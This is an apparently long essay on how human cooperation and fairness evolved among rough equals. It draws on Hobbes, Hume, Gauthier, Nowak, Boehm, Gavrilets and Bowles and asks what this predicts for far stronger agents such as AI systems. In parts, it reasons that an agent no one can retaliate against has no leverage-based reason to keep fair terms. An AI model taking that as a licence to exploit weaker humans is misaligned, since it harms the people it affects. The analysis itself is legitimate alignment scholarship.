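# Cooperation that evolved among rough equals, and what it predicts for unequal agents

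## The question, and the ideas it rests on

Prosociality is the disposition to help, share and keep to fair terms with others, whatever the motive. Humans show a great deal of it, even towards people who are not their relatives. This puzzles evolutionary theorists, because natural selection favours individuals who leave more offspring than others do. One family of theories explains it by the conditions of early human life. On this view, groups competed, and those whose members helped one another tended to win. Within each group, no individual could safely dominate the rest, because the rest could resist, join forces or leave. Fairness therefore developed under rough equality, a balance of strength in which no party can ignore the harm or loss that another can cause it. If so, such fairness may not extend beyond the group, and may fail when one side becomes much stronger than the other.

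*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (Cameron Berg, 2022) proposed building the mechanisms of human prosociality into AI systems. A commenter under the post asked whether human values look as they do, and stay stable over a lifetime, only because people evolved and still live among many "other agents with roughly equal power". Berg admitted to not having thought much about this, but reasoned that if the critique is right, ordinary prosocial behaviour should be less stable in a world with huge imbalances of power, much as trusting strategies do badly wherever others exploit the trusting.

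Other commenters made similar points. One wrote that prosociality needs "relatively equivalent power levels" and quickly goes wrong without them, citing how humans treat animals that are not pets. Another started from the view that people behave well because others keep them in check, but settled on a mixed view because benevolent rulers do exist, though not reliably. Some owners and rulers are kind even though a pet can do little to punish its owner and a ruler's subjects may have no way to remove the ruler.

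Berg's post did reply to a related worry, that human values might become dangerous in a far more intelligent mind. Berg argued that intelligence in humans has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour, or perhaps a weak positive one. That may be right, but it is barely relevant to the commenter's question, because the evidence compares people who differ in intelligence but hardly differ in how much they depend on everyone else. Even very clever people live among millions of others who can sue them, shun them or vote them out.

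### Hobbes and Hume on the strong and the weak

The premise of equality is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes granted that some men are stronger or quicker than others, but denied that the difference matters much, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. The equality he describes is one of exposure to attack, since nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else.

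In Hobbes's argument, equality leads first to war. Equal ability gives men equal hope of getting what they want, two men who want the same thing become enemies, and each then has good reason to strike before the other does. The misery of that war, the fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life bring them to terms, under which each gives up his claim to everything provided that the others do too. Equality therefore gives men a reason to seek terms, but they keep them only "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". Later in the book, in a chapter on the kingdom of God, Hobbes writes that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule all the others as he saw fit. Hobbes needed this point to rest God's dominion on power. It also implies that a person, or any other agent, that nobody can hurt has no reason to accept terms.

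In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asks when rules of property and promise are useful. They would be of no use in a world of limitless plenty or among people who loved their neighbours as themselves, and in a famine or a shipwreck they give way to self-preservation. Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". The laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not bind us at all. They would hold their possessions by our permission, and only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them. Hume says that society "supposes a degree of equality", and that between us and them there would be only command and obedience.

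Hume's real cases are less tidy than his imagined one, and more useful. He thinks animals plainly stand in this position. Europeans in the Americas were tempted to *imagine* that the native peoples did too, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that the colonists misjudged the gap, or found it convenient to. They also abandoned humanity, which was supposed to remain when justice lapsed. Hume is patronising about women but still makes a substantive point. He says men acting together have the bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but women are commonly able to break up the men's confederacy through charm and social skill, and so come to share in the rights of society. A party that would lose any fight may have something else that the stronger party wants, and the stronger party may be strong only while it stays united.

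Hume also gave an account of how justice spreads. Its rules begin in the family, then extend to a society of several families, and then to separate societies once these begin to deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". People extend the rules as they discover that doing so is useful. On this account, the rules do not cover creatures with whom such dealings are impossible, however many there are and however much they can suffer.

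### Morality as a bargain, and the people it leaves out

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most complete modern attempt to build a morality on these foundations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier starts with people who take no interest in each other's welfare. Each could gain from cooperating, but would gain still more by cheating while the others keep their word. If everyone acts on that incentive, nobody cooperates. Gauthier's solution is for rational people to become "constrained maximizers", who keep agreements when they are among others disposed to do the same. This disposition earns them the trust that makes cooperation possible.

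The terms come from a bargain. Each party measures its concession as a share of what it stood to gain, and the reasonable agreement is the one that makes the largest such share as small as possible. Gauthier's bargainers know exactly who they are and what they own. Under a proviso adapted from John Locke, they may not bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off. In 2013 Gauthier gave up the bargaining approach and proposed choosing the outcome that gives the worst-placed party the largest possible share of its own potential gain from cooperation.

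The proviso keeps a robber from using the gains of robbery as a bargaining advantage, but it gives no one a reason to bargain with a person who has nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties to such a contract must be able to add to the joint product, or at least threaten to disrupt it, and differences in natural talent make domination possible again even after every past injustice has been cancelled. Without some restriction on the starting point, the outcome may be the one that the philosopher John Rawls dismissed as "to each according to his threat advantage".

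Martha Nussbaum (2005) points out that Rawls's contract is still between parties roughly equal in power and resources, so that none can dominate the others, and that Rawls took this condition from Hume and treated it as essential. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, rejects the condition. She argues that Hume's account of when justice makes sense is too narrow, because love and compassion tie people together as well as advantage, and that a theory of justice need not require rough equality. Brian Barry, another critic, called the view he opposed "justice as mutual advantage". According to *Someone Else's Shoes* in the London Review of Books, Barry's complaint was that unequal advantage at the start produces unequal advantage at the end, because the weak settle for less for fear that the strong will refuse any bargain. Barry understood justice as an impartial concern for others,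 whether or not we depend on them, according to *Liberty, neutrality, equity* in Times Higher Education (1997).

Most of this is criticism of the moral views of Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier. One can accept Barry's whole argument and still expect a party with nothing to fear to ignore it. Nussbaum's remark about love and compassion, however, concerns what motivates people, so if it is true, it affects the prediction as well as the ethics.

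Defenders of the contract have tried to include those it leaves out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several attempts. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people already contribute, or would if others accommodated them, and that healthy people have reason to buy insurance against becoming disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers count the trust that dependent people place in their carers as a contribution. Both arguments expand what counts as a contribution, but some people may still have nothing to offer. Andrew Cohen argues that animals can gain moral standing through agreements between people. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane agrees, she has duties to Rosko, even though Rosko has offered her nothing. Julia Tanner objects that this makes the dog's standing depend on Bob's tastes, and people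 tend to protect some animals and not others.

### Leverage and care

Hume's terms, justice and humanity, give two routes by which a weaker party may come to be well treated, which are leverage and care. Leverage is what a party can withhold from or impose on another that treats it badly. Care is valuing another's welfare for its own sake, whether or not the other can repay or retaliate. Power asymmetry is a difference in what parties can take from, impose on or withhold from each other. As it grows, the weaker party's leverage shrinks. Care does not inherently depend on the balance of power, but it varies from one strong party to the next, may not reach strangers, and, as Hume noticed of the colonists, can give way just when there is most to gain from cruelty.

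The two can also combine. Rosko has no leverage of his own, but Bob cares about him, and Jane wants Bob's cooperation. The weak can therefore benefit from the care of a third party who has leverage over the strong.

When a strong party treats a useful and dangerous neighbour well, it can be hard to tell whether the reason is care or the neighbour's leverage. Cases where leverage is missing or has recently changed are more informative. Good treatment of the truly helpless points to care. If a party behaves worse as soon as it can no longer suffer for it, leverage was probably the main reason it behaved well before.

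### Three ways for helping to evolve

Biologists state the puzzle of helping in terms of a cost and a benefit, both measured in reproductive success. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006), a cooperator bears a cost c to give someone else a benefit b, while a defector bears no cost and gives no benefit. In a well-mixed population, defectors always do better than cooperators, so the cooperators die out, even though a population of only cooperators would have the highest average success. For cooperation to survive, some mechanism has to direct the benefits of helping back towards helpers. Nowak lists five such mechanisms, of which three matter most here.

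Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes as the helper. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness r exceeds c/b, where c is the reproductive success the helper loses and b is what the relative gains. Relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins, so a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a cousin more than eight times. The rule doesn't require the relative to be able to help in return, so it applies to a helpless infant as much as to a grown brother. This makes kin selection the most obvious evolutionary source of care between unequals.

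Direct reciprocity is helping a partner because the same partner can return the help or withdraw it later. Nowak's condition for it is w > c/b, where w is the probability that the same two individuals will meet again. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. One accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation, so a more generous version that sometimes overlooks a defection does better. Nowak states that both partners must be able to provide help. If one can't, reputation can partly make up for it through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those whom others know to be helpful. For this to work, the probability of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b. The weak then gain some protection if onlookers hear of the mistreatment and the strong party needs those onlookers.

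In group competition, selection acts on both individuals and groups. In Nowak's simple model, cooperators help only members of their own group. Defectors reproduce faster within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often. Because the total population cannot grow, each split drives another group to extinction. When selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation can evolve if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With a maximum group size of twenty, the benefit must be more than three times the cost if there are ten groups, and more than one and a half times the cost if there are forty. Biologists have argued over models of this kind for decades. It matters for the present question that cooperators in the model have no reason to help outsiders and that they succeed at another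 group's expense.

### How much retaliation is enough

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, can illustrate the role of leverage. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, the temptation. Two cooperators receive R each, and two defectors receive P each, with T > R > P. Suppose the pair play repeatedly, with a probability w of another round after each one, and each player responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

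A player who keeps cooperating can expect R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−w). A player who cheats now takes T once and P from then on, or T + wP/(1−w). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity is the special case where T=b, R=b−c and P=0. With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the threshold is 0.5.

P is a player's disagreement point, meaning what it gets if the two reach no agreement or their agreement breaks down. If one player becomes stronger, it can take much of what it wants by force or do without the partner, so its P rises towards R while the weaker player's stays at 1.

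| Stronger side's P | Required probability of another round | Expected length of the relationship at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 3 | 1.00 | no finite number |

The weaker side would still keep the agreement at a probability of 0.5. The stronger side's threshold rises slowly at first, then steeply. When P goes from 1 to 2, the weaker side's leverage halves, but the threshold rises only from 0.50 to 0.67. At P=2.8 the stronger side needs 0.91, and at P=3 retaliation no longer deters it, because the worst the weaker side can do leaves the stronger side no worse off than cooperating did.

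Cooperation can sustain itself when w meets the threshold, but two players who defect in every round are also in a stable position, at any value of w. Nor does a growing gap between the players have to end in open conflict. At P=2.8, the weaker player could offer the stronger one 3.5 and keep 2.5, instead of splitting the gains 3 and 3, and the stronger player's threshold would fall to 0.68. This illustrates Barry's complaint. The weak can often keep the peace by accepting worse terms, so unfair bargains should appear well before bargaining stops. If allies join the weaker player in punishing the stronger one, the stronger player's P drops again, and this kind of alliance is what Hobbes meant by confederacy.

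Care enters the same arithmetic as a weight on the other player's payoff. If a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing, a player who values the partner's gains at two thirds of its own does as well by cooperating as by defecting in a single round, even with no threat of later punishment. At P=3, where retaliation alone had failed, a weight of only one fifth lowers the threshold to 0.78, because the stronger player now minds what a breakdown would do to the weaker one. A little care can therefore sustain cooperation there, as long as the relationship is likely to last.

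### Origin, stability and other kinds of agent

The commenter's question to Berg combines several claims. People are said both to have "evolved in" a world of near-equals and to "live in" one, and the question arose over a plan to give machines human-like dispositions. Each claim needs its own evidence, though it is easy to slide from one to the next.

Rivalry between groups and rough equality within them may have selected for prosocial dispositions among our ancestors. Even if this claim about origins is true, it does not follow that people today check whether someone can retaliate before being decent to them. A disposition may have spread because it was advantageous and still work in the individual as plain concern for others. Berg mentions that young children help when they see someone struggling with a task, and it would be odd to suppose that they do so to protect their disagreement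 point.

Whether rough equality keeps people decent *now* is a separate question from how their decency evolved, and either answer is compatible with any evolutionary history. Kin selection might have produced our sympathies, while courts and gossip keep us acting on them today. Or the sympathies might be enough by themselves. Researchers can test this by changing the balance of power between people, or finding cases where it changed, and seeing whether their conduct changes too.

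Findings about people do not automatically apply to an agent that does not share human ancestry or does not need human company. The threshold above applies to any agent that pursues payoffs of that form, whatever its history, so the argument from leverage still holds, including the point at which retaliation stops working. But the weight humans give to others' welfare has causes that include kinship and probably a long childhood in other people's care. An agent without those causes would give weight to others' welfare only if something else led it to do so.

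## Forager bands that hold down would-be rulers

Hobbes thought the weakest man could kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Anthropologists have reported both kinds of killing in small societies that have no police and no chief whom anyone must obey. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, built a theory of human politics on such reports. He argued that people in these societies remain roughly equal because most of them watch for anyone who tries to dominate the rest, and push that person back down.

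### Boehm's survey

In a 1993 article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm asks why people in independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live as political equals, when the African great apes and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states have marked dominance hierarchies. Earlier anthropologists mostly attributed this equality to unplanned circumstances. Nomads cannot accumulate much wealth, for example, and a leader has trouble building authority in a band whose members keep changing. Boehm thought these effects could be powerful, but that none of them could explain equality in general, since some egalitarian peoples are settled gardeners and others keep cattle. Most egalitarian peoples do live in small local groups and have an ethos that disapproves of bossiness.

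Boehm proposed that followers deliberately keep their leaders weak. He used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for a group whose ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to rule them. The desire to dominate persists in such a group, and Boehm (1999) argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that the weak must keep dominating the strong to remain equal.

To learn how followers do this, Boehm compared ethnographic accounts of egalitarian bands and tribes, including farmers and herders as well as foragers. He was looking for deliberate action against domineering people, so he left out some cases that looked similar. The Gebusi of New Guinea, for instance, killed supposed sorcerers, whom they saw as unusually aggressive. Boehm excluded this case because the anthropologist Bruce Knauft did not think the Gebusi were consciously singling out aggressive people.

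The survey is good evidence about the methods egalitarian groups use, but because of how its societies were chosen, it can't show how common such groups were in the past or whether a group without these methods would soon have a ruler. Boehm later acknowledged that the project had to rest on "slim ethnographic evidence".

The sanctions run from mild to lethal. People criticise or ridicule a man who acts as if he were above them, and ignore any orders he gives. They can also stop treating him as a leader, or move away from him. If all this fails, they may kill him. Boehm points out that an entire community can readily do this in societies without feuds, because the man has no bodyguards or loyal police.

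Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, a wronged man could kill the offender by stealth, at little risk to himself. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to a vengeance party of another people, the Arunta. A Yaruro "chief" in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. The Yaruro case suggests that pursuing private advantage in the group's name could be enough to endanger a leader, even one who was not violent.

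Killing a would-be ruler is harder where clans avenge their dead, since it may set off a feud. His own clan can put him to death without setting off further killing. Allies matter even where there are no clans. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, argues that a group needs to be unanimous before it punishes someone. If a bare majority acts and the man's friends defend him, the resulting split may do more damage than the original offence.

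All of this gives the camp leverage over its strongest man. He may have little to fear from any one neighbour, but if he can't reach agreement with the whole camp, he faces exile or death. The survey doesn't explain why anyone not yet harmed would get involved, since confronting a violent man is dangerous and those who stay out of it benefit too.

### Why a bystander would take the victim's side

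In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets tried to answer this with a model. He thought the standard theories of cooperation were a poor fit because they ignore the difference between a bully and a victim, and because among animals the punishers are usually the bullies.

The model starts with a group of individuals who differ in strength. Each finds several units of a resource, such as food, and another individual, the bully, challenges the owner for each unit. Both can either fight or only make a show of resistance. If neither fights, the owner keeps the unit, and if only one fights, that one gets it. If both fight, the stronger is more likely to win, and both are harmed, the loser more than the winner. Individuals inherit two thresholds for how large an advantage in strength they need before they will fight, one for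 defending and one for attacking.

When fighting is harmful to those who fight, evolution in this model produces something like ape society. Individuals fight only if they are relatively strong, and weaker owners give up their finds without fighting. There is little violence, but the strong take a lot from the weak and have many more offspring.

Gavrilets then adds a bystander who sees the dispute and can join the owner's side. Fighting harms the bystander, and the owner keeps the unit if the pair win, so the bystander can benefit only by stopping the bully from getting richer.

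It can do so because individuals compete to reproduce. In the model, an individual's share of the group's offspring is

w = R^β / (sum of everyone's R^β),

where R is the amount of resource the individual holds and β measures how strongly reproduction favours the rich. With β above 1, doubling one's holdings more than doubles one's weight in this competition. Gavrilets gives a simple example in Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?*. Three individuals, A, B and C, have one unit each, so each has a third of the offspring. A then robs B, leaving them with two, none and one. If β is 2, A's weight is four and C's is one, and C's share drops from 33% to 20%. C has lost 40% of its expected offspring in a dispute between two other individuals.

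For β = 2, the sum in the formula equals R² + (N−1)(mean² + variance), where R is the individual's own value, N is the group's size, and the mean and variance are those of the other members' values. An individual therefore does best when it has a lot and everyone else has equal amounts. Gavrilets calls the resulting pressure to protect the weak from the strong the "egalitarian drive".

The pressure depends heavily on β and on the size of the group. If everyone starts with one unit and one individual robs another, each bystander loses the following part of its expected offspring:

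| Group size | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 40% | 82% |
| 5 | 0% | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 58% |
| 15 | 0% | 12% | 48% |

If β is 1, the robber gains exactly what the victim loses and bystanders have no reason to care. In larger groups, the robbery does less harm to each bystander. These figures exaggerate the effect of one robbery, because each individual in Gavrilets's simulations had fifty encounters. But they show why helping evolved more easily in small groups with steep hierarchies.

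A reason to help is not enough if helping does the helper too much harm. Gavrilets sets the strength of a coalition at S = s̄n^α, where s̄ is the members' average strength, n is their number (here always two), and α measures how much they gain by fighting together. When α = 1, the pair's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. When α = 2, the pair is four times as strong as its average member, and when α = 3, eight times. In simulations with 200 groups of ten, helping evolved only when α was at least 3.

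That is a demanding condition. Johnson and MacKay (2015) review the engineer Frederick Lanchester's mathematical laws of combat. Under these laws, fighting strength rises in proportion to numbers if a battle is a series of duels, but with the square of numbers if everyone can attack everyone else. Gavrilets's pairs therefore have to do better than the square law. This is probably because the helper alone bears the harm of helping, while all the other bystanders share in the benefit. In the simulations, winning did only 10% to 40% as much harm as losing, so helping was much less harmful to the helper when victory was nearly certain.

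Gavrilets suggests that more helpers would strengthen the effect. Under the square law, three partners would fight like one individual nine times as strong as their average, which is slightly better than two partners would do with α = 3. Real camps often have more than one bystander, so the condition may be easier to meet than it looks.

When helping evolves, bullying becomes much rarer but never disappears, and some inequality remains. None of this depends on kinship, reciprocity, reputation or competition between groups. Gavrilets describes the motive that evolves as "help if helping is feasible" and speculates that it later grew into empathy and compassion as people internalised the rule, though the model doesn't include that step. In the model, bystanders compare the coalition's strength with the bully's and become less likely to help as the bully gets stronger.

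### Coalitions do not always favour the weak

The bystander in the 2012 model can only help the owner or stay out. An earlier model, in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008), lets bystanders join either side. Whom they help depends on how they feel about the two opponents. Individuals like each other more after winning on the same side and less after fighting each other, and these feelings slowly fade. Coalitions follow the square law. Small changes in conditions, such as how many members notice each conflict, could move the group suddenly from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always support each other.

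Within an alliance, members did about equally well whether they were good fighters or not. But members of different alliances could do very differently, so alliances did not necessarily make the whole group more equal. When new members inherited the friendships of a parent or role model, a single alliance of the entire group could form within several generations. Larger groups made alliances more likely because more conflicts brought allies together. In the 2012 model, where bystanders needed a personal stake in the outcome, larger groups made alliances less likely.

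Observations of other primates also give reason for caution. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) lists nineteen samples of coalitions among male primates, mostly macaques. In fourteen of them, males more often formed coalitions against someone ranked below both partners than against a male ranked above both. The two chimpanzee samples differ from each other, with eight of thirteen coalitions directed upwards in one and five of nineteen in the other.

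Ihara's model offers an explanation. When three individuals compete for status and every member of the winning side gains the full benefit, the weakest has reason to support the strongest, because that side is most likely to win. The two weaker individuals unite against the strongest only if the winners must divide a fixed prize and stronger members take more of it, so that a strong partner leaves less for the other. A group can therefore have many coalitions and still have a tyrant, if the tyrant rewards supporters well.

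### Weapons and language

Lower-ranking male chimpanzees sometimes join forces to stop the top male taking too large a share, though this doesn't change anyone's rank, according to Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*. They argue that lethal weapons, together with humans' growing dependence on one another, undermined a system based on physical strength. Chimpanzees who want to overthrow a powerful male have to do so with their bodies. Nonhuman primates use tools, but Gintis and colleagues know of no case in which one used a weapon to injure or kill a member of its own species.

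A spear reduces a stronger man's advantage, as Boehm had also argued, because it can kill from a distance and a weaker man can use it well. The bully can carry a spear too, but he can't watch everyone all the time, and his extra muscle no longer protects him much. In terms of Gavrilets's model, weapons reduce the differences in strength and can make an attack less risky for the attackers. Gintis and colleagues think that leaders then had to persuade people because they could no longer frighten them, and that eloquence and political skill came to increase reproductive success.

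It is uncertain when this change happened. Gintis and colleagues think that humans probably had sharpened, fire-hardened spears 500,000 years ago, and that modern humans have hunted with long-range projectiles for at least 50,000 years. The earliest well-preserved weapons that are clearly lethal are wooden javelins from Schöningen in Germany, found near the butchered remains of more than a dozen wild horses. But evidence of hunting doesn't show whether people also used these weapons against bullies. Rock art in Spain's Remigia cave shows as many as ten archers standing around a man full of arrows. The scene may be an execution, but it could also be a raid, and it seems to date from the early Neolithic, far too late to show when such executions began.

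Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, treat language as the starting point. They model a band with fifteen males who want to dominate, resent being dominated, and have no concern for one another. Each male's dominance score rises until age 25, then falls to zero at death at 50. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a factor for how well they can organise through gossip. When that factor is very low, one male is always on top. At about 0.15, the whole band sometimes outranks him, but a strong enough male in his prime can still take over until he ages. Above about 0.35, the band is always in control.

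Calmettes and Weiss conclude that equality came before weapons, since a group of rivals could not safely arm itself. Boehm thought that language and effective weapons may both have come before equality and made a sudden rebellion possible. The evidence can't settle the order, but the two explanations are compatible on the main point, which is that a plot requires people who can agree on it in private and is much safer with weapons they can throw.

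### Did killing bullies make people milder?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that humans evolved to be less aggressive because, over many generations, groups killed their most aggressive men, who therefore left fewer children. As Ihara summarises the hypothesis, groups of *Homo sapiens* could kill bullies because language allowed them to conspire, which no other species could do. Wrangham and others compare the process to the domestication of animals and call it self-domestication.

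The main physical evidence is that human faces and skulls have become more feminine in shape since the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. This fits the hypothesis, but faces can change for other reasons, and we can't tell from skulls who killed whom. A much older sign of reduced male aggression is the small canine teeth of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human lineage that lived millions of years before *Homo sapiens*. Male primates use their canines as weapons against rivals, so some of the decline in aggression probably began without anyone using language to conspire.

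Ihara used the three-player model to test whether coalitions could select against strength. They could, but only when the two weaker players unite against the strongest, who can then have a lower expected payoff than one or both of the others. This is more likely when players lose little by fighting relative to the value of the prize, and when partners fight much better together than apart.

If Wrangham is right, the leverage people once had over one another produced a mild temperament that persists even when nobody is threatening them. Some decency towards the weak would then depend less on the current balance of power. But a man with a mild temper may still not care about other people, and may exploit them calmly. The killings in Wrangham's account also required planning and patience, so they would have done little to remove the capacity for deliberate violence.

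### How equal were early foragers?

The argument so far assumes that our ancestors lived much like the mobile bands that anthropologists have visited. Boehm wrote that humans were basically egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago. Singh and Glowacki (2022) dispute this in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*. They reviewed findings from 34 regions and argue that foragers have lived in a much wider range of societies than the standard account includes, among them large, settled and hierarchical ones. For instance, peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America did not farm, but they caught and dried huge quantities of salmon and had nobles and slaves.

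Most of the foragers anthropologists have studied in recent times live on land that farmers did not want, whereas early humans also had access to rich coasts and rivers. Singh and Glowacki concede that few direct signs of social diversity exist in Africa between about 130,000 and 12,000 years ago, the period that matters most, so they argue from ecology. People there ate foods, especially from the coast, that tend to support large groups and hierarchy in societies we can observe. Both this argument and Boehm's are indirect, because neither side can observe the politics of people who left only bones and tools.

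Many archaeologists take some Ice Age burials as evidence of rank. In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (2015), David Wengrow and David Graeber propose that the same people moved deliberately between hierarchy and equality, probably with the seasons. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether early humans were egalitarian by nature, because the same individuals could accept a leader's authority at one time of year and refuse it at another.

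Recent egalitarian foragers differ in how actively they maintain equality. McCall (2024), in *The Evolution of Equality*, distinguishes weakly egalitarian societies, which have no real political hierarchy and only small differences in wealth or power, from strongly egalitarian ones, which also have demanding norms of sharing and actively enforce them. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) analysed 666 ethnographic observations from four African forager groups and found six mechanisms that help to maintain equality, including residential mobility, widespread sharing, and the opportunity to get resources and information for oneself. People who can find food anywhere and move whenever they like can often deal with a bully by leaving. They can also stop cooperating with him, a possibility that Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, examine in models of unequal partners. Leveling practices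 such as food sharing and monogamy, which also feature in theories of war between groups, may reduce differences in reproductive success without anyone confronting a bully.

Boehm's picture also applies mainly to men. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, he says that equality among foragers is often mostly equality among males, though women in mobile bands had far more political influence than women in ancient Athens. This recalls Hume's remark about the confederacy of men. Armed hunters can protect one another from a tyrant and still give their wives less say than they have themselves.

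If Singh and Glowacki are right, some of our ancestors may have lived under rulers for long periods, which makes it less certain that human fairness evolved mainly under rough equality. But the same evidence supports the claim that equality lasts only while the balance of power supports it. People with the same evolved dispositions lived as equals in some places and kept slaves in others, and the difference seems to have depended a lot on what a few of them could control.

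### Why rulers came back

Gintis and colleagues think the egalitarian order lasted until people began to accumulate material wealth during the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. According to Boehm, from about five thousand years ago people increasingly lived in chiefdoms with hereditary leaders, and some of these chiefdoms grew into powerful and often despotic states.

Weapons were still available, but the weak stopped using them on their rulers. Boehm's remark about bodyguards probably explains part of this. Someone who controls a full granary can feed guards, who make assassination much more dangerous. Followers who share in the wealth also have something to lose if the ruler falls, as in Ihara's case where the weak do best by backing the strong. And people who depend on stored food or improved land can't easily leave a bad leader. Wealth therefore weakens several of the sanctions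 in Boehm's survey at once, even though the ruler is no stronger or braver than anyone else.

The resulting rulers were sometimes extremely harsh. Boehm describes degrees of despotism that are "truly staggering" by the standards of other mammals. Many rulers no doubt cared somewhat about their subjects, but whatever concern for others humans had evolved did not reliably prevent despotism once subjects had lost their leverage.

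### One against all the rest

Members of an egalitarian band can differ greatly in strength, but they must be able to form a coalition that can beat any one of them with losses its members are willing to accept. Rough equality here is a relation between each individual and the rest of the band together.

Gavrilets's formula for coalition strength gives a rough idea of how large a strength advantage a group can overcome. Suppose fourteen people unite against one bully. If their strengths add up, they are stronger than a bully up to fourteen times as strong as their average member. Under the square law, the limit is 196 times. If only two people will act, the limits fall to two and four times. Whether a group can restrain a strong man therefore depends less on his strength than on how many others will act together.

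The model by Calmettes and Weiss has a similar limit. With a gossip factor of 0.35, one male must score slightly more than five times the band's average to outrank everyone else combined. With a factor of 0.15, he needs only slightly more than twice the average, so someone who is not remarkably strong can control a band that organises poorly.

Beyond the limit, this form of protection fails. The group may still ridicule and disobey the strong member, but it can no longer back this up with force. Bystanders like those that evolved in Gavrilets's 2012 model would stop helping, because they help only when it is feasible. The weak may still be able to leave or to withhold work that the strong member needs. If they can do neither, how they fare depends on whether the strong member cares about them.

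Even a king cannot defeat everyone else unaided. His power comes from guards, officials and soldiers, any of whom may desert or kill him, so he must treat at least some people well enough to keep them loyal. The closest example in this evidence of someone who could defeat everyone else alone is the dominant male in Calmettes and Weiss's simulations, and even he loses his position when he gets old.

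## War between groups as the origin of altruism

Boehm's theory explains how the members of a band keep one another from ruling, but not why some of them would risk their lives for the rest. Charles Darwin had already suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe with many "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members", always ready to help and defend each other, would "spread and be victorious over other tribes". Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, tested whether this could have happened.

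Brave and generous people tend to leave fewer children than neighbours who let them do the fighting. Altruism, in the evolutionary sense, is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises that of others in the group. As in Nowak's model of group competition, altruists therefore become rarer within each tribe, and become more common overall only when a tribe with many of them replaces a tribe with few. Many biologists expected the losses to outweigh the gains, because migration between groups keeps them genetically similar. If every tribe has the same share of altruists, one tribe's victory over another doesn't make altruism more common. Bowles, an economist, tried to estimate how large these effects were.

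### The condition for altruism to spread

In Bowles's model, an altruist gives up c so that a random member of the group gains b. Both are measured in offspring, on a scale where someone who neither gives nor receives help has one. All the land is occupied, so a group can grow only by taking over another group's territory. This assumption makes it harder for altruism to evolve, because being healthier or better fed gives a generous group an evolutionary advantage only if it helps the group survive.

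In each generation, a group faces a decisive contest with probability κ (kappa). The contest may be a war or a natural disaster. A group that fails dies out, and a group that survives doubles in size, fills the vacant territory and splits in two. Relative to its present size, a group's expected size in the next generation is therefore

(1 − κ) + 2κ × (its probability of surviving a contest).

Let λ (lambda) be the increase in a group's probability of surviving when it goes from no altruists to all altruists. Altruism can then increase the group's expected size by up to 2κλ.

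Within the group, an altruist has c fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour, but leveling reduces this gap. If all members put a share τ (tau) of what they get into a common pool, which the group divides equally, the altruist ends up only (1 − τ)c behind. If τ is two thirds, someone who gives up three units falls one unit behind the others, because the others also bear part of the loss.

An equation devised by George Price combines the two effects. In a large group it gives

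change in the share of altruists = (variance between groups) × 2κλ − (average variance within groups) × (1 − τ)c.

The first term is the gain from contests, which matter only insofar as groups differ. The second is the loss within groups, which happens only where altruists and selfish people live together. Geneticists write F_ST for the fraction of all genetic variance that lies between groups, so the variance between groups divided by the variance within them is F_ST/(1 − F_ST). Altruism spreads if

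F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − τ)c/(2κλ).

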